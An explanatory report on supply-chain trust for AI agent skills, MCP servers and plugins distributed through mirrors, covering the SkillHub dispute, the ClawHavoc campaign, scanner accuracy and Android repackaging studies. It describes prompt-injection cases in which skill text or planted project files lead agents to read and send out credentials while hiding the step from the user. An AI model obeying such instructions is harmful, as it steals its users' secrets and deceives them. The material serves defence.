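# Trust and provenance when agent extensions spread through unofficial mirrors

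## What agent extensions are and how copies of them reach users

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in steps, reading files, running commands, calling other services and using the results to decide what to do next. An agent extension is an add-on that gives an agent new instructions, tools or code. The common kinds are skills, MCP servers and plugins. Community marketplaces list hundreds of thousands of skills alone. Many users get their skills from a server that copies an official catalogue, a site that collects entries from several catalogues, or a store that serves one country, rather than from the author. A user can't tell from the copy alone whether someone changed it, how old it is or who made it. Software distribution has had this problem for decades.

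### Skills, MCP servers and plugins

A skill is a folder that must contain a file called SKILL.md, which has a short header followed by ordinary prose. The folder may also contain scripts, reference documents and templates. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the official description of the format, requires only two header entries, a name and a description of what the skill does and when to use it. The author's name and the version number are optional free text, so anyone who edits the file can write anything there. The agent loads a skill in stages. It reads the names and descriptions of all installed skills at startup, the body of SKILL.md when the model judges that the skill fits the task, and the other files when the body refers to them. As Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, scripts are an exception because the agent runs them and sees only their output.

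Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December, and several dozen agent products now read it. One reason to want other people's skills is that they can improve an agent's performance more than skills it writes for itself. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that on the SkillsBench benchmark, human-curated skills raised agents' success rate by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered it by 1.3.

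An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from November 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside software. A local server runs on the user's machine, and a remote one runs on its operator's. In the weather tool example in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the server sends the tool's name, a plain sentence describing what it does and a list of the inputs it expects, and the model chooses among tools by reading such descriptions. Developers were downloading the protocol's software development kits more than 400 million times a month by late July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

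A plugin is a package that bundles skills, MCP server settings and sometimes other components, so that a user can install them in one step. Each agent product used to have its own plugin layout. In August 2026, a group that included Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI published a common one, Agent Plugins 1.0, which GitHub announced to its users in *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026). A file named plugin.json identifies the plugin, one folder holds the skills, a file named mcp.json lists the servers to connect to, and further folders hold components that only one product supports. These product-specific components can include hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments. Red Hat's August 2026 guide to securing plugins for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, describes hooks that run at the start of every session, before the user has typed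 anything. Agent Plugins 1.0 leaves publisher identity, provenance and signatures to others (Kirschner, *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*, 2026).

### Why the prose matters as much as the code

Someone who installs an ordinary programming library also runs a stranger's code, often with access to all their files. Extensions carry the same risk, but the instructions written for the agent add a new one. A false sentence in a library's manual does no harm until a person believes it, whereas SKILL.md is a manual that an agent reads and carries out with whatever permissions its user has.

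Red Hat shows two versions of the same skill. In the harmless version, the agent should read a project's settings file and report any missing entries. The altered version adds instructions to always read the files that hold the user's Amazon and GitHub credentials first, supposedly for accuracy, to include their contents in a request to a certain web address, and not to trouble the user with this step. The scripts are the same in both versions, so a tool that scans code for malicious patterns has nothing to find. Red Hat advises having a person read skill files as closely as code that runs with full permissions.

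Malicious instructions written in prose are less reliable than malicious code, because a model can refuse to follow them. Li and colleagues note that models respond differently to identical attacks of this kind, so a user can hardly count on refusal. Red Hat describes a test in which Pluto Security planted text in a project folder where a plugin from Anthropic's official marketplace would pick it up. All five planted texts looked like ordinary project conventions, and all five led Claude Opus 4.6 to leak local secrets without flagging the text. The damage also depends on where the agent runs. On Anthropic's API, a SKILL.md runs inside a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. Under Claude Code, the same file can run with the user's full local privileges unless the user turns on isolation.

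Approval is the part that matters most for copies. Li and colleagues observe that once a user approves a skill, the approval holds in all later sessions and attaches to the skill's identity rather than to the text the user saw. If someone later changes the text, the approval still applies.

The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification treats tools as arbitrary code execution. Under the specification, a client should distrust descriptions of what a tool does unless they come from a trusted server.

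### From the author to the user's machine

In an invented example, an accountant named Lena writes a skill called invoice-sorter. Its SKILL.md explains how to file invoices by supplier, and a small script pulls the totals out of PDFs. She keeps the skill's folder in a public code repository.

Lena can change the skill in the repository, and so can anyone else with write access or a stolen login that has it. According to Red Hat, a user who installs a Claude Code plugin gets whatever is on the repository's default branch at that moment, so a bad change reaches everyone who installs the plugin until someone reverts it. If Lena's script requires a PDF library without specifying a version, the library's publisher can also change what the script does without touching invoice-sorter. Delay can also begin at the repository if Lena is slow to fix a fault.

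She then publishes version 1.4 to a registry, a service where authors publish extensions and clients (the programs that install them) look them up. Some registries hold the files themselves, as ClawHub does for the OpenClaw agent. The official MCP Registry holds only a record that points to the server's own address or to a package on a general code registry such as npm or PyPI. If the record points to a package, the operators of both registries can change or withhold what a user receives. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, a publisher must prove control of a GitHub account or web domain, and the server's name contains that account or domain. Li and colleagues found no skill marketplace that ties publication to a verified identity. A registry's operator can replace a file, move the label "latest" to another version, hold a release back for review or remove it, and a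 thief with Lena's publishing password can upload a version 1.5.

A mirror is a server that offers copies of a registry's contents, and it is unofficial if the registry has not authorised it. People use mirrors when the original is slow or unreachable from their location. Switching is easy. For example, ClawHub's command-line client can be pointed to a different registry address with one setting, according to SkillsMP's *ClawHub CLI*. The mirror's operator can then alter any file that users download from it. The operator can also delay every release and withdrawal by copying the registry only once a week or by no longer updating the mirror.

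An aggregator is a catalogue that collects entries from several registries or code repositories and may also host the files. MCP servers are meant to reach users this way. The official registry's maintainers expect marketplaces to copy its records about once an hour, and expect agent applications to consult those marketplaces instead of the registry. When the maintainers mark a server as deleted, typically for spam, malware or illegality, aggregators "may prefer" to drop it, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators*, but this wording does not oblige them to. An aggregator can also add its own ratings and scan results to an entry, and its ranking determines which of several similar skills a user sees first. Li and colleagues cite campaigns in which attackers used automated accounts to download malicious skills in bulk and post good reviews to push the skills up the listings.

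On the way, the skill may pass through a repackager, someone who changes a package (by translating it, adding code or signing it anew) and distributes the result. These changes can be useful, but a volunteer who translates invoice-sorter into Chinese rewrites every sentence the agent will act on, and a user who can't read Lena's original can't easily tell a faithful translation from one with an extra instruction.

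On the user's machine, invoice-sorter is a folder of plain files again. Other software there, including other skills, may be able to edit it, and the agent reads the files without comparing them to what the user approved. Users who never update keep the old version. Withdrawing a skill also tends not to remove installed copies. Li and colleagues describe a malicious campaign that ran through July 2026 and passed 1.7 million installations. The hosting platforms removed the skills and repositories within twelve hours of hearing about them. Copies remained on aggregator sites, in other people's repositories and on users' machines, because the skill format has no way to pass a withdrawal on to installed copies.

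### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a very common one, always gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same output, and even the smallest change gives one that looks unrelated. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. There are more possible files than hashes, so different files with the same hash must exist, but someone who wanted a poisoned file to match the hash of Lena's genuine one would need on the order of 2<sup>256</sup> guesses, which is far beyond any computer. A user who knows the right hash can therefore take the file from anybody, compute its hash and compare the two. The right hash has to arrive by a separate route, though, since a mirror that supplies both the file and the hash can swap both. A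 hash also depends only on a file's bytes, so a changed hash doesn't show whether someone corrected a typo or added code that steals data.

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed a file. Lena's software generates a private key, which she keeps secret, and a matching public key, which she publishes. To sign a release, the software computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key to make the signature, a short string distributed with the file. Anyone can then check the signature against the file and the public key. The check succeeds only if someone with the matching private key signed exactly those bytes. A mirror that alters the file therefore cannot produce a new signature under Lena's key, but it can sign the altered file with its own key and present that key as hers. The check is only as reliable as the user's reason for believing that the public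 key is Lena's, which ultimately depends on a root of trust, a key or authority that the client accepts without further proof. A signature that Lena made on a faulty release two years ago still passes the check today, and a thief who has her private key can make new valid signatures.

### Five questions about a copy

Suppose a user has a copy of invoice-sorter from an unofficial mirror. Five questions about the copy are worth asking, and a good answer to any one of them does not guarantee good answers to the rest.

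1. Is the copy unaltered? This is integrity: the copy has the same bytes as the release whose name and version it bears. The mirror might offer version 1.3 exactly as Lena published it, with a matching hash, a week after she withdrew 1.3 because its script sent invoices to the wrong address. The copy is unaltered and out of date.

2. Is it current? Freshness means that the copy reflects the registry's present state, including withdrawals and security fixes. The mirror might update every minute and offer 1.5, the newest version in the registry, which a thief uploaded with Lena's password. The copy is current, and Lena did not release it.

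3. Who released it? Lena might sign and publish 1.6 herself, from a laptop on which malware had added a line to the script just before she signed. The release is hers, but the added line appears nowhere in her repository.

4. What source did it come from? Together with the releaser's identity and the process that made the package, the source belongs to provenance, checkable information on an artifact's origin. Someone might rebuild the user's copy of 1.7 from Lena's public repository and get identical bytes, but from a side branch that she made under pressure and for this one customer. Everyone else received a different 1.7.

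5. Does everyone get the same one? When a server or a public record shows different users different histories, engineers call it a split view. Its absence proves little by itself. A regional store might give all its users an identical invoice-sorter, to which the store's operator has added an instruction to report the totals.

The questions fit files best. A user of a remote MCP server has no copy of the program to hash, and the operator can change what the server returns without publishing anything. The server's list of tools can still be copied, however. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the list must now specify how long clients may reuse it and whether shared intermediaries may store it. The agent may then choose tools from a list that is some minutes old.

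Good answers to all five questions would still not show that an extension is safe to run. In the ClawHavoc campaign of early 2026, attackers placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in one large marketplace, many with names similar to those of popular skills. Jiang and colleagues report that the skills stole API keys, cryptocurrency wallets and browser credentials. An exact, current copy of one of these skills, downloaded from the account that released it, would have stolen them too. Authors with no bad intent also publish dangerous skills. Li and colleagues cite a January 2026 scan of 42,447 skills that found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1% of them, a figure that includes careless writing as well as theft.

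## Official and unofficial mirrors of the OpenClaw skill registry

The ClawHavoc attackers used ClawHub, the skill registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent created by Peter Steinberger. OpenClaw became very popular in early 2026, and ClawHub grew with it, from 33,399 skills on 20 March to 65,175 on 22 June (Xiong and Zhang, 2026, *After the Party*). OpenClaw was also very popular in China, where access to ClawHub could be slow and unstable. By April, users there could choose between two large copies of the registry, one that Tencent had made without asking Steinberger and another that his project had approved and that ran on ByteDance's infrastructure.

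### The dispute over SkillHub

Tencent, the company behind WeChat, launched SkillHub in March 2026 with more than 13,000 skills from ClawHub. *Tencent Cloud 'Reduced' the Lobster King's Load by 180 GB*, a hostile blog post by Feng, a software founder, dates the launch to 11 March and mentions a small note on the site that credited ClawHub as the source. Steinberger learned of SkillHub on X and responded there on 12 March: "They copy yet they don't support the project in any way" (Caixin, *Tencent Denies Copying Claims by OpenClaw Creator*, 2026).

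Part of his complaint was about money. He asked Tencent to help instead of pushing his server costs to five digits, and he recalled an email from people annoyed that his rate limits (caps on how many requests a visitor may make) stopped them from copying fast enough. He also objected to "launching a mirror without even sending an email" (quoted in Chan, 2026, *騰訊「抄襲」變「金主」*). He was open to mirrors in principle, and according to a report on CoinEx, he told Tencent that the two sides could have made SkillHub an official mirror that synchronised downloads with ClawHub.

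Tencent replied that SkillHub was a localised mirror for users in China and always credited ClawHub. According to Tencent's figures, reported in TechNode's *Tencent responds to OpenClaw SkillHub dispute* (2026), SkillHub served about 180 GB to users in its first week but fetched only about 1 GB from ClawHub, without sending requests in parallel. A mirror fetches a skill once and then serves its own copy to users. CoinEx puts the week's downloads at 870,000. Tencent said the mirror had reduced the load on Steinberger's servers and that its staff had contributed code to OpenClaw. Feng counters that ClawHub's traffic fell because Tencent had taken its visitors.

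Both sides may have had their facts right. Transferring 1 GB costs almost nothing, so a five-digit bill must have had another cause, such as the number of automated requests, copying by other people, or copying by Tencent before the site opened. Earlier copying by Tencent is plausible because the average SkillHub download was about 207 KB (180 GB divided by 870,000 downloads), and at that size 1 GB covers fewer than 5,000 of the 13,000 skills. But popular skills may be larger than most, and the dates conflict, since Tencent published a first-week total on 12 March for a site that opened on 11 March.

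Sponsorship ended the quarrel within days. Tencent's cloud business began sponsoring OpenClaw through GitHub on 15 March, and by the next evening Tencent and Tencent Cloud were both on the project's official sponsor list, according to Caixin's *Tencent Joins OpenClaw Sponsors After Data-Scraping Spat With Founder* (2026). "Love a good redemption arc," Steinberger wrote. SkillHub apparently remained an unofficial mirror despite the sponsorship, since Shopifreaks' *ByteDance backs OpenClaw’s official China marketplace launch, upping its rivalry with Tencent* (2026) still called it an unofficial clone on 2 April.

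By then OpenClaw had an official mirror. According to Caixin's *ByteDance’s Volcengine Powers AI Growth With OpenClaw Partnership* (2026), OpenClaw announced a China mirror of ClawHub on 1 April, which Volcengine, ByteDance's cloud unit, had agreed to help build. The notice on the site limits ByteDance's role to technical support. TechNode's *OpenClaw launches official China mirror with infrastructure support from ByteDance* (2026) reports that ByteDance gives no guarantees and takes no responsibility for the mirror's availability.

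### Four meanings of "official"

People who call a mirror official may mean that the law permits the copying, that the registry has authorised the mirror, that the mirror's files match the registry's, or that its operator has a duty to delete whatever the registry removes. A mirror can meet any of these conditions without meeting the others.

| Where the user gets the extension | Legal permission | Registry's authorisation | Technical fidelity | Duty to pass on removals |
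|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillHub | Yes, if ClawHub's present licence applied in March | None at launch | Unverified | None known |
| Official China mirror | Yes | Yes | Unverified | None known |
| skills.sh and SkillsMP | Depends on each repository's licence | Not applicable: they link to authors' repositories | Files come from GitHub; listings can be out of date | None known |
| Aggregators of the MCP Registry | The registry invites copying | A general invitation, with no approval of individual sites | Records can be about an hour old; packages come from elsewhere | None: dropping deleted servers is optional |

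Legal permission was the strongest part of Tencent's case. Chan points out that OpenClaw uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute the work. Under OpenClaw's *Skill format* rules, every skill on ClawHub has an even looser licence, MIT-0, which doesn't require people to keep the author's copyright notice. Anyone may use, change and redistribute the skill, including commercially, and the author can't choose stricter terms. The rules are undated, so they may not have applied in March. If they did, Tencent didn't need anyone's consent to copy the files, and it credited ClawHub voluntarily.

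People with worse intentions have the same freedom. If Lena had published invoice-sorter on ClawHub, a repackager could lawfully rewrite its instructions, remove her name and distribute the result. A licence to copy files doesn't entitle anyone to unlimited use of the server that holds them, so Steinberger's rate limits were compatible with the licence. Feng and Chan treat the rest of the dispute as a matter of manners. They think a large company should talk to a small project before copying its catalogue, and should contribute something if it benefits.

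Authorisation shows that the registry's owners chose a mirror's operator, but it helps users only if they can find out which address the owners authorised. A site's name is a poor guide, because anyone can register a lookalike address. ClawHub lists a skill called Configure Clawhub Domestic Mirror, which redirects the registry's command-line client to a lookalike address containing "clawhub-mirror". Its script makes the change permanent by editing the user's shell configuration, and ClawHub's security review warns that the skill also includes unrelated instructions. By contrast, Kunpeng's *Manage Skills Supply Chain and Install Only Officially Maintained Built-in Skills*, guidance for Huawei's server platform, describes ClawHub's main site as the only official marketplace and all third-party mirrors as unauthorised. A user who followed it would probably avoid the ByteDance-hosted mirror too.

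None of the coverage of the dispute documents tampering by SkillHub or the official mirror. Even Feng, who had every reason to mention tampering, complains only of copying. This is weak evidence that the mirrors are faithful, because none of these accounts describes a comparison of the mirrored files with the originals. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, checked every file of six skills against the SHA-256 hashes that ClawHub's API supplies, and the same procedure would work on a mirror's files. But users who can't reach ClawHub, who need mirrors most, can't do this. Xiong and Zhang found that the public repository of ClawHub's published skill files, a convenient reference for researchers, went offline between March and June.

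If SkillHub was ever a complete copy of the current registry, it probably did not remain one for long. ClawHub had a little over 10,700 skills in mid-February and 33,399 by 20 March. SkillHub's total of 13,000 would be consistent with a full copy made around the beginning of March, or with a later selection. "Localised" might mean only a nearer server and a Chinese catalogue page, or it might mean translated instructions, in which case the files would differ from ClawHub's by design.

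The disclaimer on the official mirror concerns availability, and TechNode mentions no commitment to remove a skill when ClawHub does. The mirror may do so immediately, since it is built on top of ClawHub and could fetch the live catalogue each time, but users would still be relying on how the service happens to work. Companies can also lose interest in running a mirror. Tencent will shut QClaw, an OpenClaw-based assistant it launched in the same week as the SkillHub dispute, on 24 December 2026, according to TechNode's *Tencent’s QClaw to stop operating on December 24* (2026). SkillHub is a different service, but no known agreement obliges Tencent to keep it running or up to date.

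Unlike mirrors, catalogues such as skills.sh and SkillsMP mostly list skills that remain in their authors' GitHub repositories. Users get the files from GitHub, so an author's correction can reach new users at once. SkillsMP indexes over four million skill files. However, the information a catalogue adds can go out of date. For example, the author may have changed the files since the scan that produced a security verdict. A working link also doesn't prove that the account belongs to the original author, and skills.sh has listed cloned skills.

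The MCP Registry's position is nearly the opposite of ClawHub's in March. Its maintainers invite copying, so an aggregator needs no special permission, and users can't assume the maintainers have checked a site just because it carries the records. The records only point to packages, so an aggregator could alter one to send users to a different program without changing the genuine package.

### ClawHavoc and the original registry

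Kunpeng's guidance also calls third-party mirrors the primary source of malicious skills, but the malicious skills in the published counts were found on ClawHub itself. The security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills on the registry at the start of February 2026 and found 341 malicious ones, about one in eight. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) attributes 335 of them to a single campaign, which the company named ClawHavoc. By 16 February the registry had passed 10,700 skills and Koi's count had reached 824. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) gives 1,184 malicious skills and 247,693 installations for the campaign, without naming who counted them. The higher figure needn't contradict Koi's, since attackers kept uploading skills, but only Koi's count has a published method and, for the first 341, a list of names.

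The attack depended on the skills' documentation. The attackers typically disguised the skills as useful tools, such as a YouTube summariser or a cryptocurrency wallet tracker, and gave 29 of them names that imitated the ClawHub client. A typical skill's instructions contained a "Prerequisites" section. Windows users who followed it downloaded a program in a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners could not open. Mac users pasted a command into their terminal that fetched Atomic Stealer, a data-stealing program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. The malware was never in the skill's folder, so a mirror's users could have been infected even if the mirror had copied the skill exactly and hosted no malware.

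ClawHub responded in February with automatic checks, including VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus engines. Later in the spring, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. One of them, omnicogg, contained a file with the old ClawHavoc command at the start, followed by 22 MB of padding to evade the many scanners that skip very large files. Another security company, JFrog, had disclosed this skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May. ClawHub removed all five after Unit 42 reported them.

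### Whether a regional store's scan adds safety

A store that copies from such a registry could improve on it by refusing bad skills. One AI-tools directory's entry on Tencent's store, *SkillHub*, describes a selection of 50 skills as vetted by Tencent for security. This third-party description is thin evidence by itself. Tencent's Zhuque Lab does develop a serious scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model to compare a skill's description with what its files do. In April 2026 the lab reported the results of running it on nearly 50,000 ClawHub skills, but the report doesn't mention SkillHub.

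The scan turned up a skill that had passed all of ClawHub's checks. Its stated purpose was to recover the state of distributed computer systems, and it came with professional documentation and a Python script of about 337 lines. The script fetched data from a remote server, decoded it in whatever order the server specified, and loaded it with Python's pickle module, which can run code hidden in the data. Whoever controlled the server could run any code on the user's machine. The server had gone offline by the time of the scan, so Tencent demonstrated the attack with a simulated server. AI-Infra-Guard rated the skill high-risk because it combined fetching, decoding and loading data, each of which is common in legitimate software.

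The best argument for a second scan is that different tools detect different problems. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), a study of the registry's scanning pipeline, reaches a similar conclusion about ClawHub's scanners. SkillSpector, a tool from Nvidia, examines a skill's instructions and capabilities, and its warnings often mean that the skill could do a lot of damage if something went wrong, without implying abuse.

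But a regional store gains less from scanning than Tencent's example suggests, because ClawHub now runs AI-Infra-Guard too. A store that ran it on copies from ClawHub would mostly repeat the registry's own check. The scanner also makes many mistakes. Yang and colleagues tested it on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills with three language models, counting a safety score of 60 or less as a block. Depending on the model, it caught 79.8% to 87.5% of the malicious skills and wrongly blocked 7.3% to 13.6% of the benign ones.

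With GPT-5.4 as its model, AI-Infra-Guard caught 86.1% of malicious skills and blocked 8.5% of benign ones. Suppose that 390 of a store's 13,000 skills, or 3%, are malicious. At those rates, AI-Infra-Guard would stop about 336 of them, let 54 through, and block about 1,070 harmless skills. Roughly three out of four blocked skills would be harmless, so the operator would need people to review the blocked skills or would have to accept losing the harmless ones. Relaxing the threshold to keep more harmless skills would also let in more malicious ones.

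ClawHub's own moderation rules blocked no benign skills in the test but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones. skill-vetter had the best overall result. With its best-performing model, it missed 7.0% of malicious skills and blocked 6.3% of benign ones. None of the hubs in the study uses it, and SkillsMP, the largest catalogue, had no scanner.

Xiong and Zhang examined the verdicts that ClawHub displays. Of the registry's 65,175 skills in June, 61,990 had a usable result from each of three scanners: one based on a language model, one that searches for suspicious patterns in the files, and VirusTotal. For 23,702 of these skills, or 38%, at least one scanner raised a flag and at least one did not. Only 446 skills drew flags from all three. Most flags were "suspicious" verdicts, and the language-model scanner labeled just one skill malicious.

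To find out which scanner was right, two people with security experience judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then resolved their disagreements. By their verdicts, the language-model scanner found 61.06% of the skills that deserved a flag, VirusTotal 25.11% and the pattern scanner 21.67%. The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged. These rates come from a pool of 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive, so they may not hold for the whole registry. The reviewers also flagged anything that warranted a closer look by a person, whereas Yang and colleagues tested only clear cases and excluded skills that were merely risky or suspicious, which are the ones that take up the operator's time in a real store. That difference probably accounts for much of the gap between the two studies.

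A regional store could be more useful if it stayed small, because a person can read 50 skills in full and reread them when they change, but nobody will do that for 13,000. On ClawHub, 77.86% of skills had neither a star nor a comment in June, so the typical entry carries no visible sign that another user has looked at it. If Tencent reviews its list of 50 this way, it offers a check that ClawHub lacks, though only for those 50 skills and the versions its reviewers read.

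### What a faithful copy is worth

An exact mirror of ClawHub made on the day of Koi's first audit would have contained 341 malicious skills. One made between March and mid-May would have included omnicogg. A mirror also reproduces the registry's popularity figures if its operator copies them. According to Tencent, researchers at the security company Silverfort found that anyone could inflate a skill's download count on ClawHub, and they used this to push a test skill with a hidden data leak to the top of the rankings. OpenClaw agents that chose skills for themselves preferred those with the most downloads.

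Some skills can also change their behaviour without changing their files. Money-radar, another of the five that Unit 42 found, advised users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore on brokers and banks. Before each answer, it fetched a list of about 60 products from its publisher's server, with links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations on every machine at any time without changing the skill's hash.

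Besides speed and availability, a faithful copy lets users benefit from other people's work on the original. Unit 42 published SHA-256 hashes for most of the malicious skills it described. Someone with an exact copy of one of these skills from a mirror can look up its hash and learn that researchers have found malware in it. If a repackager has translated omnicogg or corrected a typo in it, the malware is the same, but the hash is different and appears on no list.

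## Altered copies: Chinese Android stores, Xcode, PyPI and cloned skills

When a copy differs from the original, the person who changed it may be the mirror's operator, an uploader or an impostor. The operator controls every file on the server and could give different users different files. An uploader adds an altered copy to a store or catalogue that accepts files from the public. The operator may not know about it, and an honest operator will delete it once someone reports it. An impostor runs a site that imitates the mirror or the registry. The impostor has to lead people there first, but nobody at the real site can delete the files on the fake one.

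The best counts of altered copies come from Android. Every Android app carries a signature, so researchers can tell whether two copies were signed with the same key.

### How Android signing works

An Android app is distributed as an APK, an archive of its code, images and settings. Android won't install an unsigned APK, but developers make their own signing keys. The matching certificate holds the public key and details about the owner, such as a name, that the developer types in. According to the Android Open Source Project, no central authority has to sign an app, and Android doesn't check app certificates with one. Since Android 7.0, the signature has covered the whole file, so even a tiny change invalidates it.

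Each app also has a package name, which tells the phone which app a file belongs to. When a file has the same package name as an installed app, the phone treats it as an update. Google's *Sign your app* explains that the phone allows the update only if the file's certificate matches the installed app's. A developer who signs with a different certificate must choose a new package name, and the phone then installs the file as a separate app.

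Suppose Lena turns invoice-sorter into an Android app, signs version 1.0 and puts it on her website. A repackager downloads the app and adds code that sends every invoice to his server. This invalidates Lena's signature, and he doesn't have her private key to sign the app again. He creates his own key, types "Lena" into the certificate, signs the altered app as version 1.1 and uploads it to a regional store.

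Tom installed Lena's 1.0 a month ago. When he tries to install 1.1 from the store, his phone detects that the keys differ and blocks the update. Mei has never had the app, so her phone has no earlier certificate to compare. It checks only that the file matches the certificate packed inside it. The file does, so the phone installs the app. Under the update rule, Mei's phone will then reject a genuine 1.2 from Lena but accept one from the repackager.

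Engineers call this arrangement trust on first use. It protects Tom because his first copy was genuine, but only if the repackager keeps Lena's package name. If the repackager changed the name, Tom's phone would install the altered app next to the real one.

A different key doesn't prove tampering, however. Google holds the signing keys for apps that have joined its Play store since August 2021, so a developer may sign the same app with another key for other stores. RuStore, a Russian app store, warns developers that using different signatures in different stores is a common cause of failed updates.

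Skills lack even the protection Tom has, because the skill format doesn't require a signature. When a skill's files change, the agent has no earlier key to check them against.

### What researchers found in Chinese app stores

Google Play has been largely unavailable in China since late 2010, and most Android users there get their apps from stores run by phone makers, internet companies and specialists. In January 2014, *Which Android App Store Can be Trusted in China?*, by Ng, Zhou and colleagues, compared the stores' copies of popular apps with the originals. The researchers took 25 of the most downloaded apps, downloaded the official files from the developers' websites, and looked for the same apps in 20 Chinese stores and Google Play. This gave them 506 files.

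Only 35 of the files, or 6.9%, were identical to the official ones. Another 302 had the right package name and version but a different hash. The stores had an older version than the developer's website in 66 cases and a newer one in 76, so the official sites were often out of date too. The remaining files were corrupted or had a different package name.

Ng and colleagues rated 36% of the files "critical", meaning that the code, permissions or signature differed from the original. The signatures suggest that most of these files had not been tampered with. About 95% of the critical files still had the developer's certificate. Someone without the developer's key could not have altered the code and kept the signature valid, and phones would have rejected a file with a broken signature. The most likely explanation for most of these files is that developers made slightly different versions for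 different stores. Google Play's results support this, since 9 of its 23 files were critical, a slightly higher share than in the whole sample.

The stronger evidence of tampering is a group of ten files, about 2% of the sample, that unknown parties had signed. Three were imitations with altered package names, each in a different store. One of these stores, Taobao's, let ordinary users share apps they had not made. The other seven, which included copies of WeChat, Weibo and UC Browser, all came from a store called Mumayi and had a certificate in the name of "Android" instead of the developer's. Ng and colleagues could not determine whether stores, developers or outsiders had made the changes they found. Their sample covered only very popular apps, so the rate for obscure ones could be quite different.

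In a much larger 2018 study, *Beyond Google Play*, Wang, Liu and colleagues collected data on 6,267,247 apps from Google Play and 16 Chinese stores in August 2017, then checked in April 2018 which apps the stores had removed. Whenever their software found a new app in one store, it immediately searched for the same app in the other 16, so that updates released between searches would not distort the comparison.

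The researchers counted an app as fake if it used the name of a popular app but had a different package name, after filtering out common names such as "Flashlight". They identified clones by looking for apps with the same package name but different signing keys, like the repackaged invoice-sorter. They also looked for apps with different package names and keys that shared more than 85% of their code, excluding common advertising and other libraries. They counted an app as malware if at least ten antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged it.

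| Store | Fake apps | Same package name, different key | Similar code, different package name | Malware | Share of malware removed by April 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 0.03% | 4.0% | 17.8% | 2.1% | 84% |
| Huawei | 0.33% | 11.5% | 18.8% | 4.7% | 26.9% |
| Wandoujia | 0.39% | 6.0% | 21.2% | 8.0% | 34.5% |
| 25PP | 0.35% | 7.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% | 19.6% |
| Xiaomi | 0% | 8.0% | 20.1% | 9.1% | 32.5% |
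| Tencent Myapp | 0.53% | 8.2% | 22.7% | 11.2% | 8.8% |
| Baidu | 0.48% | 11.0% | 17.4% | 12.2% | 24.0% |
| PC Online | 1.89% | 8.6% | 23.3% | 24.0% | 0.01% |

In 11 of the 16 Chinese stores, more than 10% of the apps were malware. All but two of the stores required developers to submit a copyright certificate and said that they inspected apps before publishing them. Tencent claimed to inspect its submissions by hand, but Wang and colleagues said the data seemed to contradict this.

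Google Play did far better on malware and removals, but copying was common there too. Its share of apps with similar code was close to the 19.6% average for all 17 stores. Stores with more copying didn't always have more malware. Huawei had the highest share of apps with the same package name but a different key, and the lowest share of malware of any Chinese store. Wang and colleagues examined 100 random pairs of these same-name clones and concluded that every pair involved repackaging. One app appeared in 15 stores under 11 different keys. A repackager may only want to replace the advertisements and collect the income, which is theft from the developer but may do the user little harm.

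Only 38.3% of the malicious apps matched a clone, compared with 86% in a well-known collection of 1,260 samples from 2011. The uploaders had apparently written the rest themselves or copied them in ways the methods missed. Comparing a store's files with the originals would not have exposed malware that the uploaders wrote themselves.

Some of the apps flagged as malware may also have been harmless. The store run by 360, a Chinese internet company, required developers to process their apps with its packing tool, Jiagubao, which makes code hard to read. "Jiagu" was one of the 15 most common malware labels in the study, so some antivirus engines may have flagged apps only because they had been packed with the required tool.

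Hashes were a poor guide to tampering as well. Wang and colleagues found 546,703 apps that had different hashes despite having the same package name, version and developer. Version 8.7.0 of the music app Kugou had 14 different hashes. The researchers inspected these copies and found that they differed only in a small file recording which store the user had come from. If a skill mirror made similar changes to measure its traffic, a hash comparison would flag every file on it, and a user would have to read the differences to find a malicious change.

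These rates describe 2017 and 2018, and at least one of the stores, HiApk, had closed before the second visit. *A Large-scale Temporal Measurement of Android Malicious Apps* (Shen, Vervier and Stringhini) uses 2019 and 2020 data on harmful apps found on 11.7 million devices running the same security product. Harmful apps stayed available for an average of 77 days on Google Play and 34 days in other stores, and some reappeared in another store after the first removed them.

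That result measures something different from the earlier ranking, though it seems to reverse it. Shen and colleagues studied how long a harmful app remained available, not how many of a store's apps were harmful or altered. They also estimated each app's time in a store from the first and last installations they saw, so an app with few installations will tend to show a short stay even if the store never removed it. The later data does weaken any claim that an official store removes harmful apps quickly. *Scaling Up* (2025), a study of ways to detect Android malware, treats repackaging as a current threat.

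### XcodeGhost: an altered tool for making apps

In all these cases, someone altered a finished app. In 2015, an attacker instead altered the program developers use to make apps, and the developers then signed and published the resulting apps themselves.

Xcode is Apple's tool for building iPhone and Mac apps. In 2015 the installer was nearly 3 GB and could be very slow to download from Apple's servers in China, so some developers got it elsewhere. From about March that year, someone posted links to copies of Xcode on Baidu's file-sharing service in forums popular with Chinese iPhone developers. The links ranked on the first page of Google's results for a Chinese search for Xcode downloads. When researchers examined the copies that September, all versions from 6.1 to 6.4 were infected, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps*.

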